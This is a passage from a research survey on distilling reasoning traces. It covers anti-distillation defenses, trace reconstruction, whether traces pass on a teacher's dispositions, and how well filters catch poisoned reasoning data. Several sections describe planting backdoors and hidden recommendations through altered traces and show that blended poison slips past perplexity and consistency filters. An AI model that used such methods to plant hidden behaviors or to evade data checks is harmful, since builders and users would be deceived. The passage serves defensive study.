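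On GSM8K, a teacher that still solved 70% of the problems produced traces that left a Llama student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only after the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. The teacher normally solves about 89%, so this protection gives legitimate users more wrong answers. They may also see reasoning that switches language or breaks into meaningless fragments, as in examples from *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, a 2026 proposal for a gentler method.

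### Rewriting the finished trace

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leave the teacher unchanged and have a second language model rewrite each finished trace. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, had already tried a version of this that removes the teacher's self-talk and puts each intermediate conclusion before its justification. Ding and colleagues report that it works on students of up to 32 billion parameters, while Ma and colleagues call its effect limited.

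Ma and colleagues had a separate model propose instructions for the rewriting model, and scored each instruction by how much it lowered the accuracy of three small proxy students. With the highest-scoring instruction, the rewriting model turns ordinary reasoning into dense, formal, technical prose. The researchers then tested that instruction on students not used in the search. The teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and the rewriting model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

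| Student | GSM8K, original traces | GSM8K, rewritten traces | MATH, original traces | MATH, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 44.2% | 13.7% |

The Llama students' scores on MATH dropped only slightly, but these students learned little from the original traces either, so this doesn't mean the method failed there. Two stronger students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also did worse after training on rewritten traces. Checking final answers would not have protected any of these students, because about 92% of the rewritten GSM8K solutions were correct.

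That is slightly more than the teacher achieved on its own, because the much larger rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. An owner who uses its best model as the teacher would not get this gain. The next table separates the effect of the protection from the effect of the correction for the 3-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K.

| Teacher | Rewriting model | Teacher's accuracy, before and after rewriting | Student's accuracy, original and rewritten traces |
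|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 120 billion | 88.8%, 91.6% | 57.7%, 8.6% |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8%, 89.3% | 57.7%, 23.6% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8%, 88.1% | 57.7%, 30.2% |
| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5%, 93.3% | 54.5%, 19.9% |

Rewriting still cost the student 27 to 35 points when the two models were the same size, and the teacher's accuracy hardly changed.

Difficult vocabulary alone does not explain why students learn so little. When Ma and colleagues told the teacher to use the same dense style from the start, its students came within 3% of those trained on ordinary traces. The difference may arise because a teacher solving a problem has to write down the steps it needs, whatever its style, while a rewriting model already has the complete solution and can compress or bury those steps. The researchers did not test this explanation.

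It is less certain that the rewritten traces are nearly as useful to human readers. A language model rated 150 MATH traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. The rewritten traces averaged 3.83, the originals 4.01, and traces from antidistillation sampling 2.71. But the winning instruction is explicitly intended to make the text obscure to non-specialists, and a language model is a poor substitute for a student who wants to understand a solution. Ma and colleagues report no ratings by people.

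### A signature that the student reveals

The rewriting model can also plant what Ma and colleagues call a watermark. In 10% of the traces, it adds a statement linking an arbitrary key to an arbitrary reply, without changing the solution or the answer. If the owner later suspects that a model trained on these traces, the owner asks that model about the key and checks for the reply.

The researchers tested this on GSM8K, running 100 trials for each combination of model and number of queries. They measured the false alarm rate on models that had not trained on the traces.

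| Student | Detected after 5 queries | Detected after 20 queries | False alarms after 5 queries | False alarms after 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The smaller Llama student had learned the link only weakly. If one matching reply counts as detection, its 55% detection rate after five queries implies that it gave the planted reply to about 15% of queries. At that rate, 20 queries would lead to detection in 96% of trials, close to the 99% observed.

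The low false alarm rate is an improvement on an older method, which replaces words with chosen synonyms and wrongly flagged untrained models in 76% to 80% of trials with five queries. But the new method's trials repeat queries to only three models, and evidence against a competitor would need tests on many independent models. Even a true detection shows only that a model was trained on the marked text, which may have come from a public dataset.

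The signature is a harmless backdoor with the key as its trigger. The student trains on the key and the reply together, so this is a case of an edited corpus. The training set had roughly 5,200 problems, and about 520 traces contained the statement, far more than the ten that planted a VPN recommendation in the experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues.

This is good evidence that a student can pick up a link its trainer never intended from passages inside otherwise sound reasoning, but weak evidence that an owner could install a harmful behavior of its choice. An arbitrary reply, like the fictional textbook, is a single association that contradicts nothing the model already knows. Complying with dangerous requests or sabotaging code would require the student to act differently across many situations, often against its earlier training. Ma and colleagues did not try to plant such behaviors.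 The loss of mathematical skill is even less relevant, because a student that fails to learn to solve problems has not acquired a new goal or habit.

The two uses also differ in how easily a student's developer would notice them. A student that solves 9% of school mathematics problems instead of 58% would fail its first test, and its developer would probably discard the data. The signature doesn't affect answers to ordinary questions, so a developer who didn't know the key would have no reason to suspect it.

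### Deleting the sentences that steer the reasoning

Altered traces are less useful as a defense if a competitor can recognize them. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) therefore delete a few sentences and leave the rest of the trace unchanged. They mostly delete what Bogdan and colleagues, in earlier research, called thought anchors, which are sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of the trace and the answer. Examples are a decision to try another method or a remark that something has gone wrong.

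To find these sentences, the method first looks for attention heads that keep returning to a few earlier sentences. It then gives sentence $j$ the score

$$B(j)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{h\in R}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{i>j+4}A^{(h)}_{ij},$$

where $R$ is the set of these heads and $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the average attention that head $h$ pays to sentence $j$ while the model processes sentence $i$. Only sentences more than four places later count, because neighboring sentences attend to each other anyway.

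Hartman and colleagues first checked whether a student adopts its teacher's anchors. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and its DeepSeek teacher the same 128 traces and compared the two models' sentence scores before and after distillation. On MATH, the correlation between the models' sentence rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The overlap between their five highest-scoring sentences also grew by about half a sentence.

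The change is consistent in direction but small, and most of the agreement existed before the student saw any of the teacher's traces. No student was trained on another model's traces for comparison, so it is unclear whether the Llama student learned this teacher's anchors or just became more used to long reasoning.

The deletion method first removes sentences that express uncertainty, then those that plan and those that check earlier work. Within each group, it starts with the highest-scoring sentences. It keeps the problem setup and the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy does not change. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, student accuracy on MATH and GSM8K fell further as the researchers deleted more sentences. Deleting random sentences did much less harm. Because the method selects by type before score, the harm may come from losing plans and checks in general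 rather than anchors in particular.

The method did not always work. Hartman and colleagues list MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, among their successes in the summary, but their appendix reports no drop for any of the three students tested on it. The method also had little effect on MATH for a Llama student with 1 billion parameters, which they attribute to that student's already low accuracy.

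The deletions can also be easy to notice. Removing ten sentences lowered a language model's rating of the MATH traces from 4.62 to 4.05 out of 5, and its rating of the shorter GSM8K traces from 4.89 to 3.12. Removing 20 sentences lowered the GSM8K rating to 1.16, which means little usable reasoning remained. The shortened traces were also less predictable to another language model than traces from antidistillation sampling, so a filter based on predictability would catch them more easily.

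Hartman and colleagues' comparison may be unfair to antidistillation sampling, because any alternative looks good next to a badly damaged teacher. In their version, the teacher's GSM8K accuracy fell to 26.5% at a strength of 0.11. Libon and colleagues, using the same teacher and proxy, report at least 70% at strengths up to 0.107, so the two teams evidently used different settings.

### Students that filter, retry or train further

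Savani and colleagues assumed a competitor who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly more careful competitor. Deleting repeated passages from the traces was enough to raise the student above its accuracy before distillation at every strength of alteration that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. When the competitor could also make twice as many queries as there were problems and replace wrong solutions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of five settings. At stronger settings, both the competitor and an honest user need more queries to get correct answers. When the competitor could make as many queries as an honest user would need, the student again came close to full recovery.

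Deletion held up better than antidistillation sampling in Hartman and colleagues' own test, in which a competitor asks each question four times and keeps the longest correct trace. A small Gemma student trained on traces with ten sentences deleted scored 11.9% on MATH with or without this step. With antidistillation sampling, the step raised the student's accuracy from 7.9% to 11.0%, still slightly below the score of the student trained on traces with deletions. Each result comes from a single training run.

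Ma and colleagues tried paraphrasing their rewritten traces and giving more weight to the most informative steps, and both made the students worse. Training on the final answers alone did not help either. The signature survived paraphrasing, filtering and a method designed to remove statistical watermarks, and all three lowered the students' mathematical accuracy. Paraphrasing also made the signature easier to detect. However, the paraphraser was a 2021 tool that tends to destroy the structure of a trace, so a capable language model that rebuilt the missing steps would be a harder test.

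Some evidence suggests that such rebuilding could work. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that summaries and final answers contain enough information for another model to write substitute traces. After further reinforcement learning, a student trained on the substitutes did about as well as one trained on the full traces.

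The same team tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The altered traces made the students worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, however, the students from the two weaker settings almost matched the student of an unaltered teacher and beat a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it left the teacher too inaccurate to sell.

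Reinforcement learning can close the gap because it needs only occasional successes to learn from. Suppose altered traces leave a student with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, instead of 40%. In 64 independent attempts, it will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. Training then reinforces the successful attempts. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation mainly widens the range of problems a student can sometimes solve, and that reinforcement learning then makes the student solve them more reliably.

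Their experiments covered only mathematics and students with at most 3 billion parameters, and did not include Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces or signatures. Reinforcement learning repairs lost skill because wrong answers earn no reward. A signature does not make mathematics answers wrong, so this training would not directly remove it.

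## Do full traces carry more of the teacher's behavior than final answers?

Full traces pass on much more of a teacher's skill than final answers alone do, but it is unclear whether they also pass on more of its behavior. No experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical students on full traces and on answers alone, then compared how much of the teacher's behavior each picked up, though a paper's appendix may contain one. The result would matter to anyone who could train a student on the answers without the traces.

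### Skill depends heavily on the steps

Ma and colleagues tested whether a distiller could get around their altered traces by training on the final answers alone. The table compares students trained on unaltered traces with students trained only on final answers.

| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
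| Llama, 3 billion | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

Much of this gap probably arises because school mathematics problems take several steps, and a student that has learned to reply with only a number no longer writes those steps out.

The gap is smaller when "answer" means everything the user sees, because a visible reply often includes a short worked solution. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model that hides its traces, as the teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 27.2% of GSM8K problems before training and 42.8% after training on the visible replies. It solved 51.8% when the training data also included traces that another model had reconstructed from those replies.

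Answers alone can even teach a narrow task better than full traces. In *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student learned to answer questions by combining facts from several supplied passages. Its score rose from 34.2% to 56.2% with answers alone, but only to 42.6% with traces. On a similar test it had not trained on, its score fell from 51.6% to 47.9% with answers alone and was nearly unchanged at 52.1% with traces. These traces were the student's own correct attempts, so a stronger teacher's traces might have done better on both tests.

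Longer reasoning text does not always teach a student more. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes students that learned to operate websites from a teacher's recorded sessions. They completed 41.5% of test tasks when the sessions included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% when the researchers removed it. The passages of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters. Cutting each one to 500 characters lowered the rate to 31.0%, and cutting it to 250 lowered the rate to 26.8%. The researchers suspect that students trained on the shortened passages learned to stop in the middle of a thought. But a pilot study in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) suggests that students can learn more from traces without their redundant parts. The results probably differ because a trace trimmed this way still reaches its conclusion.

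### The closest experiments on behavior

Shen and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to testing behavior, because it kept the questions and final answers fixed and changed only the traces. The teachers came from four Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiMo, which all show their traces. For each teacher, one student trained on the real traces and another on traces that a small model had reconstructed from the question and final answer. The training questions were all mathematics problems.

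The researchers then sent the students harmful requests from the AdvBench set, and a classifier judged whether each reply was safe. Before training, 6.9% of the student's replies were safe.

| Teacher | Safe replies, real traces | Safe replies, reconstructed traces | MATH-500, real traces | MATH-500, reconstructed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16.0% | 9.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% |
| Kimi | 20.0% | 12.1% | 27.2% | 27.6% |
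| GLM | 21.9% | 11.7% | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| MiMo | 15.8% | 15.8% | 18.6% | 22.6% |

With three of the four teachers, the real traces made the student 7 to 10 points safer than the reconstructed traces did, even though the reconstructed traces made it as good or better on MATH-500. The parts of a trace that teach skill may therefore differ from the parts that pass on caution.

The evidence for inherited caution is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the student was a base model with no training in refusing requests. Even the safest student gave unsafe replies to 78% of the requests. The classifier would probably count a rambling or irrelevant reply as safe, so some students may have become less coherent rather than more careful. Most importantly, the researchers report no safety results for a student trained on the answers alone, so the experiment can show that the trace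 matters when the answer stays the same, but not that the trace passes on more than the answer does.

Other experiments lack one side of the comparison. Studies of subliminal learning mostly use short outputs such as number sequences, and show that a preference can pass to a student without a reasoning trace. In Blank and colleagues' study, a model steered toward cats generated number sequences, and students trained on them named cats about 20 times as often as an untrained model. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teachers wrote worked solutions of about 540 tokens, but no student was trained on only the results. The behavior that Syros and colleagues planted in coding agents almost disappeared without the reasoning, but that reasoning was written to mention the trigger, which an ordinary teacher's traces would not do.

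Ten altered traces planted a VPN recommendation in one experiment, and 50 to 90 question-and-answer examples made GPT-3.5 reply in German in another. The experiments used different models, behaviors and numbers of training passes, so the smaller number of traces is not good evidence that traces are more efficient.

Deleting every trace would remove clean-label poisoning, and no experiment is needed to show this. The attack changes only the traces, so the remaining questions and answers would match the clean dataset. The ten altered chemistry examples would become ordinary ones. But the student would also lose most of the skill that the traces teach, and deleting the traces would not protect against an attacker who also changed the answers.

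### More text, but perhaps not more influence

A long trace may carry more of the teacher's behavior than a final answer simply because it contains more of the teacher's choices. Some of those choices fall on divergence tokens, positions where two teachers would write different next tokens after the same text. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small fraction of tokens gave the student most of the signal about its teacher. If 2% of tokens are divergence tokens, a 200-token answer has 4 and a 5,000-token trace has 100.

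The difference is large across a whole corpus. Tang and Yen's students were trained on about 76,000 divergence tokens, roughly 11 in each of 6,943 solutions. Matching that number would take about 19,000 short answers or 760 long traces. The 2% share comes from their fairly short solutions and could be higher or lower in long traces.

However, 25 times as many divergence tokens need not push the student 25 times as hard. Training software commonly averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, as Li and colleagues do. Let $g_t$ be the push that token $t$ gives the student toward the teacher's disposition, with mean $\mu$ and random variation $\sigma$. If the tokens are independent, the average push from $n$ tokens has

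$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g]=\mu,\qquad \operatorname{sd}(\bar g)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If tokens in a trace were independent, going from 200 to 5,000 would leave the average update to the student unchanged and make its random variation five times smaller. Neighboring tokens are correlated, so the actual reduction is smaller.

The signals may also repeat one another. Blank and colleagues traced subliminal learning to a single steering vector, and every number sequence from the same teacher pushes the student toward that same vector. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, build a method for finding unknown inherited traits on a similar idea. They fine-tune copies of one base model on different datasets from the same teacher, including step-by-step mathematics, and look for a direction in which every copy moved by about the same amount. If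 $c_j(v)$ is how far dataset $j$ moved the model along direction $v$, they measure the inconsistency of that direction as

$$\rho(v)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_j\big(c_j(v)\big)}{\big(\operatorname{mean}_j c_j(v)\big)^2}.$$

If four datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along the trait, and by 0, 4, 1 and 3 along a skill such as coding, the inconsistency is 0.005 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill. The method recovered animal preferences without any labels, which supports the assumption that a trait appears in much the same way in every dataset. However, the teacher and students shared a base model, and a preference for an animal is much simpler than an attitude to risk.

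When signals repeat, each new one adds less, because the student has already learned part of the lesson. As an illustration, suppose every divergence token closes a fraction $p$ of the remaining distance to the teacher's behavior. After $k$ tokens the student has covered

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The table applies this to a corpus of 1,000 examples.

| Strength of each signal | 1,000 short answers (4,000 signals) | 1,000 long traces (100,000 signals) |
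|---|---|---|
| $p$ = 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| $p$ = 0.001% | 4% | 63% |

Full traces account for most of the transfer when the signal is very weak, but they add nothing when it is strong enough for the student to learn the behavior from short answers alone. Nobody has measured which case applies to reasoning distillation, but trace length should matter most in small corpora and for faint tendencies.

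Longer traces can't pass on more of the behavior if the teacher differs from a sound one only when a rare trigger appears, because its traces without the trigger contain no divergence tokens. A signal can also be present without affecting the student. In the number-sequence experiments of Hu and colleagues, two Llama students barely changed even at the training setting that produced the largest effect.

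### Unchecked text and stated goals

Training also tends to constrain a teacher's traces less than its answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* points out that the developers of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, rewarded correct answers and the right format without considering the content of the trace. Kimi K1.5's developers also judged traces largely by whether they led to a correct answer. Developers usually train a model's visible replies for tone and safety too, so a tendency trained out of the replies could survive in the traces. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) notes that traces may also contain hidden instructions, safety policies or private information.

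Long traces also make unusual passages harder to notice. R1 often tries an approach, drops it and starts again, so readers expect detours. Someone who edits a corpus can hide a paragraph about online privacy more easily in a chemistry trace than in a two-line answer.

A student may show what it learns from such text only in its own traces, as mostly happened in the experiment by Foerster and colleagues. Some behaviors may even pass more strongly through answers alone. If a trace has 5,000 tokens and its answer has 200, the answer supplies less than 4% of the training loss. So if the teacher flatters users only in its answers, a student trained on the whole output learns the flattery from a small share of the text, while a student trained on answers alone has no trace tokens to dilute it. Li and colleagues gave the answer tokens extra weight because long traces otherwise dominate training.

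A few traces that state a goal might also affect the student's behavior in many new situations, but this argument concerns traces that someone writes for that purpose. An ordinary teacher is unlikely to explain its attitude to harm while solving an equation, so the argument applies much less to dispositions that nobody planted.

### Traces that another model reconstructs

Many companies hide their commercial models' reasoning traces, but distillers can have another model write substitutes. Zhang and colleagues call their version Trace Inversion. They first collect questions, traces and answers from an open model, and have a second model shorten each trace into a summary like the ones commercial services display. They then train a third model to write the full trace from only the question, summary and answer. Finally, they put questions to the model with hidden traces, feed its summaries and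 answers to the third model, and train the student on the result. Collecting 10,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost them $173.

Nobody outside OpenAI can compare these reconstructions with the real traces, so the researchers also tested the method on R1, whose traces are visible. To imitate a realistic attack, they trained the reconstructing model on traces from a much weaker model, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled students. The reconstructed traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for R1's own. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student performed after training on each kind of text. JEEBench is a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

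| Training text | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| R1's answers and summaries of its traces | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| The weaker model's own traces and answers | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reconstructed traces and R1's answers | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| R1's real traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |

JEEBench is more informative than MATH-500, where even R1's real traces hardly improved the student. On JEEBench, training on the reconstructed traces closed about two thirds of the gap between training on answers and training on real traces.

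Other teams got less from the method. Shen and colleagues reimplemented it without summaries and with a smaller student. With DeepSeek as the teacher, that student solved 28.5% of GSM8K, barely more than before training. The same student solved 57.9% when trained with their own reconstruction method. Both comparisons may understate the reimplemented method because its inventors did not tune it.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) generates traces in the style of the student's own model family. A Qwen model learns to write traces for given answers from 10,000 conversations with a larger Qwen model, and a second model learns to distinguish these traces from real ones. The first model then trains to write traces that the second classifies as real. When the first model wrote traces for coding answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a Qwen student learned more from them than from Fable 5's own traces,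 scoring 59.5% instead of 52.4% on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

The lead on MBPP+ held all five times Wang measured it. On another set, HumanEval+, the lead was only 3.7 points, and the score of the student trained on real traces fluctuated between 33.5% and 66.5% during training. Each student comes from a single run. Wang works independently and also offers such traces as a service.

When another model reconstructs the teacher's trace, the student could inherit that model's behavior as well as the teacher's. With a 5,000-token trace and a 200-token answer, the teacher wrote only the answer, and the reconstructing model wrote the whole trace. If dispositions pass through word choice, most of what the student inherits should come from the reconstructing model. Tang and Yen saw a similar effect when a paraphrasing model made their students less cautious. The effect could be stronger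 with Wang's method, since subliminal learning works best between closely related models, but nobody has tested this.

A passage planted in the hidden trace, such as an owner's signature, would not reach the student unless the summary or answer repeated it. Poison could instead enter through the data used to train the model that reconstructs traces. Shen and colleagues used existing traces from OpenThoughts-114k for their version of Trace Inversion. If someone had altered some of those traces, the reconstructing model might have learned to insert the altered passages into the traces it produced for any other teacher.

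A teacher's final answers carry weak marks of its way of reasoning, which survive in traces reconstructed from those answers. Shen and colleagues took problems on which different models' answers agreed, reconstructed a trace from each model's answer, and had a judge model pick the reconstruction that looked more like one model's real trace. The judge picked the reconstruction based on that model's own answer 61% of the time, and a second judge did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results don't show whether the answers also reveal the teacher's attitude to harm, and the safety results above suggest that its caution passes less well through reconstructions than through real traces.

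### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would need two teachers built from the same reasoning model, one with a known disposition and one without it. Both would answer the same questions, and the researchers would keep only questions that both answered correctly. Li and colleagues define the value of a trace as the change in a student's score when it trains with the trace rather than on the same examples without it. The same comparison would work for behavior. If $B(T,f)$ is how often a student shows the behavior after training on text of form $f$ from teacher $T$, the extra effect of the trace is

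$$E=\big[B(T_1,\text{trace})-B(T_0,\text{trace})\big]-\big[B(T_1,\text{answer})-B(T_0,\text{answer})\big],$$

where $T_1$ has the disposition and $T_0$ does not. Each bracket compares two students that trained on the same form of text. This matters because training on bare answers can change how a student behaves, for example by stopping it from reasoning, whichever teacher wrote them.

The test would also have to separate the effect of a trace from the effect of its length. The table lists a possible set of training texts for the teacher with the disposition.

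| Training text | Examples | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 1,000 | 5,200 | 5.2 million |
| Answer only | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 million |
| Answers to more questions | 26,000 | 200 | 5.2 million |
| Trace from the teacher without the disposition, answer from the teacher with it | 1,000 | 5,200 | 5.2 million |

If traces transmit more of the behavior than 1,000 answers but not more than 26,000, the amount of text explains the difference. If they transmit more than both, something in the reasoning itself carries the behavior. In the last row, a student that acquired the behavior must have learned it from the answers. Truncating the traces would be a poor control, because the web-agent students learned less from truncated reasoning than from none.

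Batches should contain equal numbers of tokens, or the larger set of answers would also give the student many more updates. The test needs repeated runs because the gap between Tang and Yen's Qwen2.5-7B students varied by nine points from run to run. With that much variation, detecting a five-point difference between traces and answers would take about seven runs of each. Repeating the test with a backdoored teacher and no trigger in the questions would show whether long traces can pass on a backdoor that short sampled answers did not pass on.

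## Can poisoned traces be found before training?

Before training, a dataset builder can catch crude poison such as wrong answers, extreme padding or strange trigger strings. Poison blended into sound reasoning is much harder to find. In tests by Chaudhari and colleagues, a filter setting that would remove about 2 of the 10 blended traces in a set of 1,000 would also discard about 139 clean ones. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a detector designed for poisoned reasoning datasets, so builders have to rely on general-purpose filters, reading the traces themselves, and records of where the traces came from.

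### Correct answers with faulty traces

Checking final answers removes poisoned examples like ShadowCoT's but not clean-label poison, whose answers are correct. It also lets through ordinary reasoning mistakes, which may not show up later in the student's test scores.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained student models on questions about supplied texts, such as who else employed a person while they worked at a certain university. Each training trace names the type of question and picks out the relevant fact. A program wrote the traces, so the researchers could make them all correct in one dataset and all false in another, with the same correct answers in both. The table shows how often the students answered new questions correctly after this training.

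| Student | Test set | Trained on answers only | Trained on correct traces | Trained on false traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | CoTemp (events that overlap in time) | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama, 1 billion | CoTemp | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | CoTemp | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | MARCO (real search queries) | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
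| Llama, 1 billion | MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | bAbI (simple reading exercises) | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama, 1 billion | bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

In three of the seven comparisons, students trained on false traces were more accurate than those trained on correct ones. In the other four, they were about 3 to 8 points less accurate. A developer therefore couldn't reliably detect false traces from the final score alone. But the false traces did affect the students' own reasoning. On CoTemp, the Qwen student named the right question type 20% of the time after training on false traces and 47% after training on correct ones. These traces averaged fewer than 90 tokens, so false steps might do more damage in long solutions that the student needs.

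Traces can also get worse while accuracy improves. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student from DeepSeek-V3.2 on medical exam questions. They sampled 64 answers to each of 1,273 test questions and scored the most common one, and the student's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, checked the steps in one trace per question, and the share it judged to contain a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%.

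The two results are compatible because the questions are multiple-choice. Distillation corrected the student's majority answer on 159 questions, and on 123 of these the right option had already been its second most common answer. The student can choose the right option more often without getting the medical details in its explanation right.

Keeping only traces with correct answers would not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues found that the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on the 784 questions for which the sampled trace ended in the right answer both before and after distillation. If this student's correct-answer traces were used to train another model, they would pass on many false statements, and a deliberately planted one would be hard to tell from the rest.

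The error rates depend on the judge, but a clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source found the same order, with error rates of 27.4% before distillation, 40.7% after it and 2.4% in the teacher's traces. But errors did not rise on school science questions, and a weaker Mistral student made fewer errors after distillation. The effect seems to require a capable student and a short answer that leaves much of the explanation unchecked.

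Checking every step for factual errors and deleting each trace with a flagged step could remove much of a sound corpus. Kimi flagged 17.3% of the teacher's steps, far more than the expert did in the small sample. If errors were independent, a seven-step trace would contain at least one flagged step with probability $1-0.827^7$, or 74%. At the expert's rate, the probability would be 16%. Errors probably cluster in some traces, so the true shares would be lower, but the loss could still be large. The check would also miss a recommendation for a VPN, which isn't a factual error.

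### Trace length and perplexity

A length limit catches the most heavily padded traces and those from which an attacker has deleted all the reasoning. It could also catch foreign reasoning added to the end of a trace, if the addition is long enough. But R1's clean traces vary in length by a factor of more than a hundred, so an extra 1,000 tokens would often go unnoticed.

A better test would compare each trace with others that the same teacher writes for the same question. This test would still miss blended traces of normal length. Strict length limits would also remove long solutions to hard problems, which curators of small datasets often seek out.

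Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives token $w_t$ the probability $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$, the perplexity of a trace with $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity filter can catch traces that break into meaningless fragments, because gibberish has high perplexity. Fluent poison does not, and averaging over the whole trace hides short passages. For example, if a 4,000-token trace has an average surprise of 0.7 nats per token, its perplexity is 2.01. Inserting a 200-token passage that is twice as surprising per token raises it to only 2.08.

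Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether perplexity could distinguish 100 poisoned traces from 100 clean ones. A threshold that flagged 15% of the poisoned traces also flagged 18% of the clean ones, so deleting traces at random would have worked slightly better.

The comparison is flawed because the poisoned traces all came from organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. Differences between the subjects may have hidden an effect of the poison or made one appear where there was none. Comparing the same chemistry traces before and after the alteration would have been a better test.

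### A model that rates consistency

Chaudhari and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to read each question, trace and answer together and rate the trace's consistency from 1 to 10. They instructed it to flag irrelevant tangents and breaks in the reasoning, but not sensible attempts that failed. The instructions did not mention any particular brand or claim, since a real builder would not know what to look for.

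At a false positive rate of 2%, the rater caught 4% of the poisoned traces. At a rate of 14%, it caught 41% of the traces with foreign reasoning added at the end, but only 18% of the blended ones. With 100 traces in each group, the difference between 18% and 14% could easily be due to chance, but the result for added reasoning is clearly better than guessing. Blended traces were especially hard to distinguish when the poison was also about chemistry, as in the textbook recommendation.

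These rates look worse once we account for how rare poison is. If a share $\pi$ of the traces is poisoned, and a filter catches a share $t$ of the poisoned traces and flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, the share of flagged traces that are actually poisoned is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table applies this to a set of 1,000 traces, 10 of them poisoned.

| Filter | Poisoned traces removed | Clean traces removed | Share of removed traces that are poisoned |
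|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.5 | 178 | 0.8% |
| Consistency rater, strict setting | 0.4 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Consistency rater, loose setting, added reasoning | 4.1 | 139 | 2.9% |
| Consistency rater, loose setting, blended reasoning | 1.8 | 139 | 1.3% |

In the blended case, the filter removes about 2 poisoned traces and 139 clean ones. About 8 poisoned traces remain among 860, so the poisoning rate falls only from 1% to 0.95%. In a collection of 114,000 traces with the same ten poisoned ones, the same setting would discard about 16,000 clean traces. A filter that caught 50% of the poisoned traces in the smaller set could flag only about 0.5% of the clean ones if half of the flagged traces were to be poisoned.

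### Is it affordable to read 1,000 traces?

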